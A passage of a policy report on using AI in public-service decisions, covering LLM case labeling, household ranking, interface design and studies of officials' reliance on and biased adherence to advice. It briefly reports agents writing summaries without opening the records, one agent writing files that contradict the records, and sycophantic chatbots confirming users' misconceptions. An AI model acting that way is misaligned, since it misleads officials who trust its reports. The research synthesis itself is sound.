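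**Facts from case notes.** For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that wanted to know why some families stayed involved with it so long. They used Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), to label whether each of 6,031 notes from 100 cases showed progress on an activity in the family's service plan, such as a parent learning to control his anger. One of the researchers also labelled every note by hand and discussed the unclear ones with colleagues at the agency.

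The model did worse on longer cases. Moon and colleagues measured its agreement with the researcher using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.60 for the shortest quarter of cases, 0.55 for the second, 0.40 for the third, and 0.47 for the longest. In the third group, the model reported progress in 47% of the notes where the researcher saw none. Long cases often involved new problems that weren't in the plan, and these were the cases the agency most wanted to understand.

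A larger model would probably fix some of these errors. Llama missed relevant notes because it didn't recognise a hospital's initials or local mental health terms. Other disagreements had no clear answer. In one case, the agency was supposed to engage separated parents with a family mediator, but the caseworker reluctantly ended up mediating herself. The agency's staff could see arguments for and against counting this as progress, so no model could have settled it.

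**Ranking people for scarce help.** In their 2025 study, Pokharel and colleagues also used real records of 1,584 homeless households in St. Louis. Two small models, Llama 3 8B and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, compared households two at a time, and an algorithm combined the results into a ranking. The researchers ran the process twice for each model. If a model's comparisons were consistent, its two rankings should have been nearly identical, with a correlation close to 1, but the correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.48.

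The rankings also correlated only weakly with the two scoring systems that St. Louis had used (−0.20 to 0.22), and they predicted caseworkers' decisions no better than those scores did. For single adults, a household that received intensive housing help ranked above one that didn't 69% of the time under the main existing score, 62% under Llama and about 52% under DeepSeek, compared with 50% by chance. For families and young people, none of the rankings did much better than chance. Neither comparison proves that the models were wrong, because researchers have criticised the main score for bias and caseworkers' decisions depend on what housing is available. But a ranking that changes so much each time someone runs it is hard to justify.

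The 2026 follow-up by Pokharel and colleagues used the same households and got far more stable rankings, with agreement between runs of 0.85 or higher. Newer models don't fully explain the improvement, because Llama 3 8B was in both studies and its agreement rose from between 0.13 and 0.25 to between 0.88 and 0.92. The follow-up used a different measure, Kendall's tau, but this usually gives lower values than the earlier one, so it doesn't explain the rise. The researchers had also rewritten the prompt to define vulnerability and ask for a short justification, and they set the models to vary their answers very little. These changes probably account for much of the improvement.

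They also checked whether each model contradicted itself within a single run. A model does this if it puts household A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. Such a loop is called a circular triad, and counting them gives a score:

**coefficient of consistency = 1 − (circular triads found ÷ the largest number possible)**

The models scored between 0.79 and 0.93. With this many households, that means roughly 2–5% of all groups of three were circular, compared with 25% if the models had chosen at random. Qwen, a third model, gave the most stable rankings between runs but usually had the most circular groups, while Llama had the fewest. An agency should therefore check both stability and circularity, and it can start cheaply by having a model compare every pair among 30 cases. A ranking that passes both checks could still be unfair or incorrect, since a model with the same bias in every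 comparison would look perfectly consistent.

**Tasks with several steps.** *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) tested agents built on ten LLMs, most of them small or older models. It ran the agents 2,400 times on folders of records created for four public-service settings, including a hospital planning its ward staffing and a city allocating a budget. When told to write a short summary of the files, agents produced something in 86% of runs but opened the records in only 50%. Some may have taken the instruction as a request for a list of files. Even so, an official who received a summary from an agent that hadn't opened the files might assume it had read them. The agency can check by looking at a log of the files the agent opened.

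With open-ended instructions such as "Do what you want", agents read the records in 97% of runs but produced something in only 19%. The proportions were similar when Kozachek and Srivastava told them to look at the files and see what needed doing. The agents had no way to ask a question, which may explain some of this inaction. Claude Sonnet 4.5, probably the most capable model tested, was much more active. It worked on at least one unresolved issue in the records in 87% of these runs, but in 35% it wrote a file that contradicted the records. This is only one model, and no longer a leading one, but its results suggest that a more capable agent can give officials more to check.

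### Limits on which model an agency can use

The homelessness and child welfare studies used small models because their data was too sensitive to send to an outside company. A model with 7 or 8 billion parameters can run on modest hardware that the agency controls. The results are therefore weak evidence of what the best models could do with the same files, but they are relevant to an agency with the same restrictions and a similar budget.

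Protecting the data can also cause errors directly. Moon and colleagues replaced people's names with labels before Llama read the notes. When the plan called for a particular parent to do something, the model then counted notes about anyone doing it, not just that parent. Replacing each name with a consistent role, such as "mother" or "older son", might have avoided some of these mistakes.

An agency can keep its data in-house without using such a small model. In the June study by Vals AI, the open model MiniMax-M3 scored 64.1%, only four points behind the best closed model. An agency can run an open model on its own servers if it can afford the hardware, though larger models need much more of it. It should weigh the cost of that hardware against the time officials would spend correcting a weaker model's mistakes.

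Procurement rules narrow the choice further. Kozachek and Srivastava describe a European university choosing a model for an admissions assistant. Requirements on data protection and storage location, and a preference for open European models, left it with candidates such as Apertus-8B and Mistral Small. In tests without a specific task, Apertus wrote nothing but generic filler in 52% of runs. Mistral wrote very little, but none of it was filler or contradicted the records, and the university chose it. A buyer who compared only compliance documents, or only how much each model wrote, could easily have chosen Apertus.

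Agencies also have to plan for the model to change after they buy it. Digital Government Hub warns that the same prompts may get different answers later because companies keep updating their models. Companies can also withdraw a model. Kozachek and Srivastava lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 during their study and had to use its successor for the remaining runs.

A newer model isn't always better at a particular job. On the Vals AI benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 70.6%, six points below the older Claude Opus 5, and GPT-6 Sol scored 56.6%, ten points below GPT-5.6 Sol. An agency should ask for a contract that fixes the model version, requires notice of any change and gives the agency time to rerun its own cases with known answers before switching. A model on the agency's own servers stays the same until the agency replaces it, and that stability may justify giving up a few points of accuracy.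 Someone still has to update the documents the model answers from as the rules change.

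## Designing what the official sees, and when

A system can show an examiner the same output as a recommendation at the top of her screen, as links to pages in the file, or as a second opinion after she has formed her own view. Much of the evidence on these choices comes from doctors, students, recruiters and online workers, not public officials. An agency can therefore learn more from it about how people react to a display than about how much more accurate its own staff would become.

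### A recommendation, or only evidence and questions

A recommendation saves time, but people who start from one may stay too close to it. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes an experiment in which people monitoring recommendations were less likely to correct large errors than small ones, and tended to make smaller changes when they did.

The problem may grow with use. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports from his own research that people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that helped them deliberate. This reliance made them worse at spotting even obvious errors when the system later gave wrong guidance. He gives no sample sizes or figures in the article and doesn't say whether the participants were officials.

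An agency could instead show officials only evidence, or questions to answer. A Colorado tool, for instance, drafted questions instead of decisions. But this approach also hides the AI's answer when it is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared two kinds of help on 122 questions that an AI was unsure about. Some participants saw the AI's top two answers, while others worked through smaller parts of the question without seeing any answer from the AI. Where the AI was right, accuracy was 43.5% with no help, 60.9% with the top two answers and 35.8% with the smaller tasks. Where the AI was wrong, neither kind of help made a clear difference. Over all 122 questions, this works out at about 38% correct with the top two answers, 26% with the smaller tasks and 28% with no help.

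The strongest results for a plain recommendation come from intensive care. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of AI advice on 228 US critical-care physicians. Each physician decided four to six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and saw AI advice on all but one. They chose among 14 to 16 treatments that combined different amounts of fluid with drugs to raise blood pressure. Five specialists had already rated every treatment without seeing the AI's advice, and a decision counted as right if no other treatment had a higher rating.

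| What physicians saw | Right decisions | Right decisions if they had always followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians shown a recommendation clearly did better than those shown options to avoid, but their lead over physicians without AI could be due to chance. Although the recommendations were mostly poor, there is no sign that they made decisions worse.

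The physicians managed this mainly by changing the recommendation, which Sivaraman and colleagues call "advice adaptation". They did copy some bad advice. They chose the exact treatment the AI recommended 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% without AI, and the increase was about as large for poor advice as for good. But when the advice was poor, they also seemed to choose similar treatments more often, such as the recommended amount of fluid with a different choice of drugs. These choices were right far more often than treatments less like the recommendation. With only six cases, this may partly be because the best treatments happened to be close to the recommended ones.

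The other displays worked less well. One physician found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Wrong warnings also strongly influenced physicians. When the AI listed good treatments as ones to avoid, physicians chose them only 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without AI. A fraud flag on an honest claim might similarly deter an official from approving it.

Adapting a recommendation works when the right answer is close to it. An examiner who must either grant or refuse a claim cannot make a small adjustment, so the sepsis result applies better to decisions on a scale, such as how many hours of home care someone needs or when a disability began. The physicians also saw advice on at most five cases, too few to develop the habit that Spatola describes.

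### Judging before or after seeing the AI

If an examiner records her own decision before she sees the AI's, the AI can't influence what she looks for in the file. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of hiring decisions in which people who saw an automated ranking before reading about the candidates were less satisfied with their choice, and less confident in their own ability, than people who saw it afterwards. These findings don't show whether the order affected accuracy. Science News' *Is AI bad for critical thinking?* reports on a small study in which people writing essays thought more critically if they turned to a chatbot after partly working through the problem. Deciding a claim is a different kind of task, so the result may not carry over.

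Recording the first decision also lets an agency measure reliance on the AI, since final decisions alone don't show whether an examiner agreed with the AI or copied it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes the method, which requires cases with known answers. An examiner over-relies if she changes a correct first decision to follow a wrong recommendation, and under-relies if she keeps a wrong first decision despite a correct recommendation. Cases where her first decision already matches the recommendation can't be used to measure reliance.

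The main drawback is that an examiner who has to read all 1,000 pages before seeing any output saves very little time. Another is that people who agree with an AI's conclusion may look less closely at its reasoning, according to earlier research reported in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026). An examiner who has already decided to refuse may therefore accept a draft refusal that contains a serious factual mistake. Selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits one's existing beliefs, could make this worse.

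A workable compromise is to ask the examiner for a first judgment only on the point most likely to decide the claim. She could use software to find the medical evidence, record how much she thinks the worker can lift, and only then see the AI's estimate.

The examiner shouldn't tell an LLM assistant her view before asking for its assessment. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared novices solving problems with a more or a less sycophantic chatbot, that is, one more or less inclined to agree with its user. Both groups started with similar misconceptions and relied on the chatbot about equally often. But the more sycophantic chatbot confirmed many more of the misconceptions, so its users spent more time following bad advice. Experienced examiners may be harder to mislead, but the precaution is easy to take, because the software can store the examiner's first judgment where the assistant can't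 access it.

### Explanations, citations and confidence figures

Showing officials the AI's reasons often fails to reduce over-reliance, because checking those reasons is hard work. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis which found that explanations help mainly when checking them is easier than doing the task unaided, and when people have a real incentive to check. If checking takes as long as deciding the claim from scratch, a busy examiner will probably accept the AI's answer.

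Explanations can increase over-reliance on AI. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) notes that in some earlier studies, explanations made people defer more to the AI because its output looked more authoritative. An LLM can write reasons for a wrong answer as fluently as for a right one.

In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested such reasons on US online workers. Participants predicted either whether a person earned over $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. A statistical model recommended an answer, and was right 76% of the time on income and 62% on reoffending. GPT-4 then gave its own account of how each fact in the person's profile might have contributed to the recommendation, which was not a record of how the model had reached it. In the first experiment, with 284 people, these comments had no clear effect on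 participants' accuracy or their reliance on the model, whether they saw the comments all at once or one at a time in random order.

In a second experiment, with 844 people, software selected which comments to show. It predicted what the person would decide alone, combined this with the model's recommendation to estimate the best answer, and picked the comments most likely to move the person towards that answer. When this estimate differed from the recommendation, it mostly picked evidence against the recommendation. Over-reliance fell on both tasks, and people needed fewer comments, about three per case on income instead of five. The accuracy results were less consistent, as the software's selection was not clearly better than showing every comment on the income task or showing none on the reoffending task.

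Li and colleagues warn that the same method could steer people towards unfair decisions. Even when the aim is good, the method suits public decisions poorly, because the official has to give reasons for her decision but sees only the arguments the software chose to sway her. The comments the software often selected on income included some about a person's sex or divorce. If software can estimate that a recommendation is probably wrong, it would be more honest to show the official that estimate.

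Showing how confident an AI is can help people decide when to follow its suggestions. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people became better at following right suggestions and rejecting wrong ones once they could see the AI's confidence. Written explanations changed their reliance little. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites an earlier experiment in which confidence scores also helped people judge when to trust a model.

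Confidence figures can show officials where to spend their time. In the previous section's example, 90 of the system's 150 wrong answers were in the least certain fifth of its answers. An official who carefully checked only that fifth could catch at most 60% of the errors. The other 60 errors would reach her with high confidence figures, and she would probably check them less carefully than if she had seen no figure.

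Citations come closest to meeting the condition for a useful explanation, because the examiner can quickly check a linked page. But the links won't lead her to evidence that the software missed. Refusals often depend on evidence being absent, so citations make a wrong grant easier to catch than a wrong refusal.

### Warnings and steps that slow acceptance

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. In an influential 2021 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues had some online participants decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, made others wait for it, and showed it to others only if they asked. These steps reduced over-reliance on the AI more than simple explanations did, but participants rated the most effective designs lowest.

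Later work suggests that the content of the step matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people looked for errors in plans and drafts written by AI. Those who saw the assumptions behind a plan were the most accurate at judging whether it contained errors. Those who got "what if" questions did worse than people with no extra step. A list of assumptions gives people something specific to check, while an open question may only distract them. *First Impressions* also cites a diabetes prediction study in which combining explanations with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and made decisions more accurate.

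Agencies may prefer a simpler measure, such as warning officials that the system makes mistakes or reminding them that they are responsible. Kupfer and colleagues tested both in a hiring exercise with 93 people, most of them psychology students. Only ten had any experience in human resources. For each of two jobs, participants chose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated how suitable each one was. The researchers planted three errors per job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who didn't meet an essential requirement and underrated one because it didn't recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' detailed profiles.

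One group read that similar systems make errors and that participants should check all relevant information. Another read that the law made them responsible for checking the dashboard's ratings and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. A control group read only how the dashboard worked.

| Group | Right applicants chosen for the first job (out of 5) | Right applicants chosen for the second job (out of 5) |
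|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.10 | 4.46 |
| Error warning | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Responsibility | 4.16 | 4.19 |

None of these differences is clear enough to rule out chance. The warning did lead to more checking. For the first job, people who had read it opened 15 detailed pages on average, compared with 8 in the control group. For the second, the only clear increase was in reading transcripts of the applicants' chats with a chatbot, which was the wrong place to look for the planted errors. People who had read the warning also rated their own decisions more highly than the control group rated theirs, although they hadn't chosen better applicants. The responsibility message made people feel more responsible but didn't lead them to check more.

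Kupfer and colleagues also varied the dashboard. Half the participants saw one overall score for each applicant, while the rest saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. The two groups chose equally well, though the researchers recommend the more detailed version in their summary. All groups got more than four out of five right on average, which left little room for any of these changes to help.

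The effect of holding people responsible may depend on what they are responsible for. Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier research in which people performed better when they had to answer for how they decided, but not when they had to answer for the outcome. An agency could therefore ask an examiner which pages she relied on, instead of having her tick a box to accept responsibility.

Professionals can become careless too. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and varied the quality of the AI that helped them. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the résumés and judged them less accurately, mainly because of how the more experienced recruiters responded. But the Los Angeles caseworkers did better with more accurate chatbots, perhaps because they knew few of the answers and had less skill to lose. Examiners who know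 their job well may react more like the recruiters.

Slowing people down also takes staff time, and people who have to complete the same step on every claim will probably start clicking through it. It makes more sense to require the step only where an error is likely or would do serious harm, such as before an examiner accepts a refusal or a low-confidence answer.

### One disability claim shown three ways

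Suppose the software makes four errors on the warehouse worker's file. It classifies him as a supervisor because the employer's form lists him as one, although he loaded trucks. It accepts the opinion of a doctor who saw him once and thinks he can lift heavy boxes, while his regular doctor disagrees. It applies last year's version of a rule. And it misses a recent scan showing nerve damage, which is filed among handwritten notes.

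The examiner could see the result as a score, such as a 28% chance that the worker qualifies. She could see a draft letter refusing the claim because he can return to work as a supervisor. Or she could see a list of unresolved facts, with links to both descriptions of his job and both doctors' reports.

| Error | Score | Draft refusal | List of unresolved facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong job | Hidden | Visible if she compares it with the application | Exposed, with links to both descriptions |
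| Doctors disagree | Hidden | Hidden if the draft cites only one | Exposed, with links to both reports |
| Old rule | Hidden | Visible if the draft quotes and dates the rule | Hidden, because the list covers only facts |
| Missed scan | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden, unless another page mentions it |

The score would look the same with or without these errors. If it differs from the examiner's own view, she has a reason to look again but doesn't know where to look.

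The draft shows the examiner more, but it looks finished. *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) explains that people who move from producing work to checking it can become complacent. It cites a legal study in which exams written with AI help were more likely to miss hidden issues. The second doctor's opinion is a hidden issue of this kind, because nothing in the draft would prompt the examiner to look for it.

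The list takes longer to work through, and the examiner may assume that everything not on it is settled. It is still the best starting point for this claim because it shows her the two disagreements she is best placed to resolve. She could resolve them and record her findings, and the software could then draft the letter from those findings, quoting the current rule with its date. The letter would repeat any mistake she had made, so a separate model that hadn't seen her findings could assess the claim and alert her if its result differed from hers. None of the experiments above tested this sequence, so an agency would have to try it on cases with known answers.

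Even with all of this, the missed scan could still go unnoticed. The software can reduce the risk by listing the pages it couldn't read reliably, so the examiner knows to read the handwritten notes herself before she refuses the claim.

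## Planning for how officials respond to advice

However well an agency designs the screen that presents AI advice, officials may follow the advice, ignore it, or follow only the parts they already agree with. The OECD lists automation bias (deferring too readily to the machine) and selective adherence among the errors civil servants may develop as they use AI, and it asks for more research on both.

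Snow interviewed frontline officials for *From satisficing to artificing* and found that they most often combined an algorithm's output with their own judgment. Ignoring the output was the next most common approach, and deference was rare. But officials may not notice or admit that they are deferring, so experiments are better evidence of how often they defer.

### Three patterns that look alike

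Suppose the disability examiner refuses a valid claim because the software recommended refusal. She might have followed the same recommendation from anyone, including a colleague. Or she might have trusted this one because it came from software, or because she already suspected that people with back pain exaggerate.

The wrong refusal looks the same in all three cases, so researchers can only tell them apart by changing one thing at a time. To measure deference to any advice, they compare decisions made with and without it. To measure deference to machines in particular, they give all participants the same advice but tell some it came from software and others it came from a human expert. To measure selective adherence, they keep the advice and evidence the same and change a detail that might trigger a stereotype, such as the name of the person the decision is about.

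### Three experiments with Dutch citizens and civil servants

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants acted as members of a high school's board, a role ordinary citizens can hold there. The school had hired three teachers for a trial period and could keep only two, so participants had to choose whose contract not to renew.

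For each teacher, participants saw a short written assessment from a human resources (HR) officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. The researchers told a random half that an algorithm had produced the scores and the other half that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate. The scores and written assessments always conflicted, because the teacher with the lowest score had a positive or mixed assessment and a teacher with a higher score had the negative one. The researchers counted participants as following the score if they let the lowest-scoring teacher go.

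| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Citizens were about equally likely to follow the algorithm and the consultants, but civil servants were clearly less likely to follow the algorithm. In every group, more than three quarters of participants let go of the teacher with the worst written assessment instead. AMA's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, a summary of a meta-analysis, reports that consumers strongly prefer human advice when they have to decide whether to follow it.

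The Dutch results are evidence against the idea that people defer more to machines than to human advisers, but they are weaker evidence about whether people rely too much on advice. Someone who trusts software and consultants equally, and trusts both too much, would respond the same way to each. The task also had no right answer, and if the scores really were 95% accurate, ignoring them might have been a mistake.

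Participants also made only one decision, with a tool they had never used. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc point out that the best-known evidence of automation bias comes from aviation and healthcare, where people use reliable automation every day. They think officials may become more deferential as they get used to systems that work well.

### When the teacher had a Moroccan name

The March 2020 experiment also tested selective adherence. The teacher with the lowest score had a typical Dutch surname for a random half of participants, while for the rest she was called El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, who often face negative stereotypes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the test with the civil servants. In both experiments they analysed only participants of Dutch descent, which left 792 citizens and 1,203 civil servants.

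| Who followed which score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm's score | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, consultants' score | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm's score | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants' score | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Across both kinds of score, 12.3% of citizens followed a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan surname, compared with 8.6% when the teacher had a Dutch one. This gap is the main evidence for selective adherence. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the name made no difference, is 0.042 if only gaps in the predicted direction are counted, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Counting gaps in either direction raises it to 0.083. The more lenient one-directional test is defensible because the researchers had registered their prediction in advance.

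Most of the gap came from people who thought consultants had produced the score. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, 22 of 189 followed the score for the teacher with the Moroccan surname and 23 of 216 followed it for the other teacher. This difference between consultants and algorithms could be due to chance, so the gap may be the same for both. But the experiment is weak evidence that people follow algorithms selectively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also cite US experiments by Green and Chen, in which members of the public followed a risk score more closely when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk.

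The civil servants showed the opposite pattern to the citizens, following the low score less often for the teacher with the Moroccan surname (5.0% of the time) than for the teacher with the Dutch surname (8.3%).

### Whether a scandal explains the difference

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the most plausible explanation is the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch tax officials using an algorithm wrongly accused many families of foreign descent of fraud. The government resigned over it in January 2021, a few weeks before the survey went out to civil servants. A third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms.

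They offer one piece of supporting evidence. Among the 498 civil servants who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a gap small enough to be chance. This is what one would expect if news of the scandal had made the others distrust algorithms. But the comparison is weak. The published figures imply a gap of about five points among civil servants who did know and two among those who didn't, and so few people followed any score that the difference between the gaps could easily be chance too. People who know about government algorithms may also differ in other ways. And this evidence concerns civil servants' distrust of the algorithm, not how they treated the teacher with the Moroccan surname.

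Other explanations are possible. Civil servants might be less prone to stereotyping because of their training, though Alon-Barkat and Busuioc doubt this because other studies have found discrimination among highly educated officials. They might also have wanted to look unprejudiced. The survey was anonymous, but it came from a panel linked to the government, and respondents could fairly easily guess what a good answer looked like. The civil servants were also older than the citizens, with an average age of 55, and only 28.5% were women.

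The citizens took part before the scandal peaked and the civil servants took part afterwards, so nobody can separate the effect of the job from the effect of the timing. It would help to run the experiment on both groups at the same time in a country without such a scandal. If officials there followed stereotypes as much as citizens did, the job itself probably wouldn't explain the Dutch result. Researchers could also remind a random half of officials about a discrimination scandal before the task. If the reminder changed their decisions, it would show that a scandal can affect decisions, but not how long the effect lasts. Researchers could test that by surveying Dutch civil servants again, now that the scandal is several years old.

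None of these tests would settle whether officials were trying to look unprejudiced. To find out, researchers would need to study decisions that officials made in their ordinary work, without an obvious test of prejudice.

### Police officers and advice they already agreed with

An official's prior belief can also come from experience. In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested this with 124 Dutch police officers in 2021. The officers read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and had to help close off the area. For each crime, a mock AI system recommended one of two places to go. The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to learn which place most would choose. For the cash machine robbery, most would choose the one near the highway, because robbers usually escape in fast cars.

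The system randomly recommended either that location or the other one, and it gave a random half of the officers a short explanation. The officers then chose a location and rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7. They completed 294 scenarios in total.

| Recommendation | Average trust without an explanation | Average trust with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Matched officers' usual judgment | 5.26 | 5.25 |
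| Went against it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers had more trust in recommendations that matched their usual judgment. The explanations had no clear effect, although a larger study might find a small one. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it.

Selten and colleagues conclude that officers follow recommendations that confirm what they already think. Their analysis supports this only indirectly, because it links agreement to trust and trust to following, but doesn't compare how often officers followed recommendations that did and didn't match their judgment. The indirect link is also weak. A matching recommendation raised trust by about 0.4 points, and each extra point of trust raised the odds of following by about 28%. Together, these effects would raise an officer's chance of following a recommendation from 50% to about 52%. Agreement may influence officers in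 other ways, but this experiment doesn't show how much.

It also doesn't show that the officers were biased. If robbers usually escape by highway, an officer should have more confidence in advice to go there. The researchers had no record of where the offenders went, so they couldn't tell sound experience from stubbornness. Officers still rated unexpected advice above the middle of the scale, so they weren't hostile to it.

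Experience protects officials only from errors that look wrong to them. An officer may reject a bad recommendation that surprises her but accept an equally bad one that fits a mistaken habit, and she may reject good advice that would have corrected the habit. Better explanations may not solve this. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a study of predictive policing, a mix of text and visual explanations raised retired police officers' trust in the system but didn't improve their decisions.

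### A discriminatory AI and a fair one

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people filter out discrimination by an AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023 for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The participants were not civil servants, and most worked for companies with more than 50 employees.

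The researchers first had 528 people play the applicants by adding up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for doing a job, and deciding how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained two kinds of AI on the results. The "generic" AI used applicants' gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" AI left both out. Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times, with the generic AI, the fair AI or no AI, and earned more if the chosen applicant performed well. The researchers told professionals using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

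Professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from picking at random. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, whichever one they had. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use advice from software, rather than automation bias.

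But the discriminatory AI still changed who got chosen. Professionals favoured women without AI. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not remove the existing bias by nationality. A small influence can have a large effect if it always favours the same group. If an AI makes people five percentage points more likely to choose the man in 1,000 choices between a man and a woman, 50 jobs that would have gone to women go to men, even though most decisions stay the same.

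Before the task, the professionals had said which kinds of applicant they favoured. These preferences also influenced their choices, about equally with either AI or without one. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people followed the generic AI more often when its recommendations matched their preferences. This is weaker evidence of selective adherence than it sounds, because someone who would have picked the German applicant anyway will appear to follow an AI that recommends Germans.

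In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. Public officials might respond differently, because they have different duties and their pay doesn't depend on how an applicant performs. But the warning about discrimination didn't make these professionals less likely to follow the generic AI, so an agency shouldn't assume that a similar warning would work on its own staff.

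### Where people do follow bad advice

The Los Angeles caseworkers deferred to AI far more than the Dutch participants did, and wrong suggestions from the chatbot roughly halved their accuracy. Results vary just as widely in hiring studies. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people using a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, while people without AI chose candidates from each group equally often.

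The difference is probably partly due to the evidence people had in front of them. The Dutch participants could see that the written assessment contradicted the score without looking anything up. The caseworkers could check the chatbot only against their own memory of the rules. Effort also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when this took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

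How people respond to advice can also depend on who they are. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), US military cadets and members of the public identified objects with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. On easy items, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 60% lower than the public's. Cadets are more like public officials than online workers are, but identifying objects is very different from deciding a claim.

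The same examiner could therefore be sceptical of advice in one case and defer to it in the next. She is in much the same position as the Dutch participants when her screen shows two doctors' reports that contradict the software's recommendation, but closer to the caseworkers when she has only an LLM's summary of 1,000 pages.

She can also defer to a system by not looking for anything it leaves out. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, where they miss problems the system didn't flag. The Dutch, police and hiring experiments tested only what people did with advice they could see, so they can't show whether an examiner would search for a scan that the software never mentioned.

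### Matching the remedy to the pattern

If officials defer to any advice, it makes little difference whether it comes from software or a panel of experts. The agency should instead make the advice more accurate and show contrary evidence beside it, since the Dutch participants readily overrode a score when they had a reason to. It should also check the output for discrimination before any official sees it, because the Joint Research Centre's professionals did not filter discrimination out. Explanations aimed at fairness may help too. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested such explanations in parole decisions and found that they improved fairness. The study simulated both the AI's recommendations and the explanations, and it warns that this limits how far the result applies to real systems.

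If officials defer to machines in particular, the agency can ask them to record their own judgment before they see the advice. But this could make things worse if officials mainly trust advice that confirms their beliefs. An officer who has already written down "highway" may be even less willing to consider the other location. In that case, the agency could send disagreements to a second official who sees the evidence but not the first official's answer. This costs more, so it makes most sense where a wrong decision would do serious harm.

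Audits need to check for selective adherence by group, because overall figures can hide it. For example, a system might flag 200 benefit claims from people with Dutch names and 200 from people with Moroccan names as possible fraud, and be wrong about 40 in each group. If officials clear 32 of the wrongly flagged people with Dutch names but only 20 of those with Moroccan names, they catch 65% of the system's errors overall, which might look acceptable. But 20 innocent people with Moroccan names remain under suspicion, compared with eight with Dutch names.

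An agency rarely has such figures for real cases. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that calling a decision biased requires knowing what the unbiased outcome would have been. An agency can avoid this problem by copying the Dutch design, which gives officials test files that are identical except for a randomly assigned name. If decisions then differ consistently between names, the name must be the cause, even if nobody knows the right decision.

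Such a test would need about 1,070 decisions for each name to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one among Dutch citizens (8.6% against 12.3%). A large benefits agency could reach that number by pooling many officials' decisions, but a small council probably couldn't.

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) also recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The professionals interviewed by Gaudeul and colleagues complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions were right. Individuals might learn from feedback on their accuracy in a few dozen cases with known answers. Feedback on bias is harder to give fairly, because an examiner who has decided 50 test files could show a large gap between groups by chance. The agency should therefore normally report those figures for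 a whole office.

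## Deciding when officials should overrule the system

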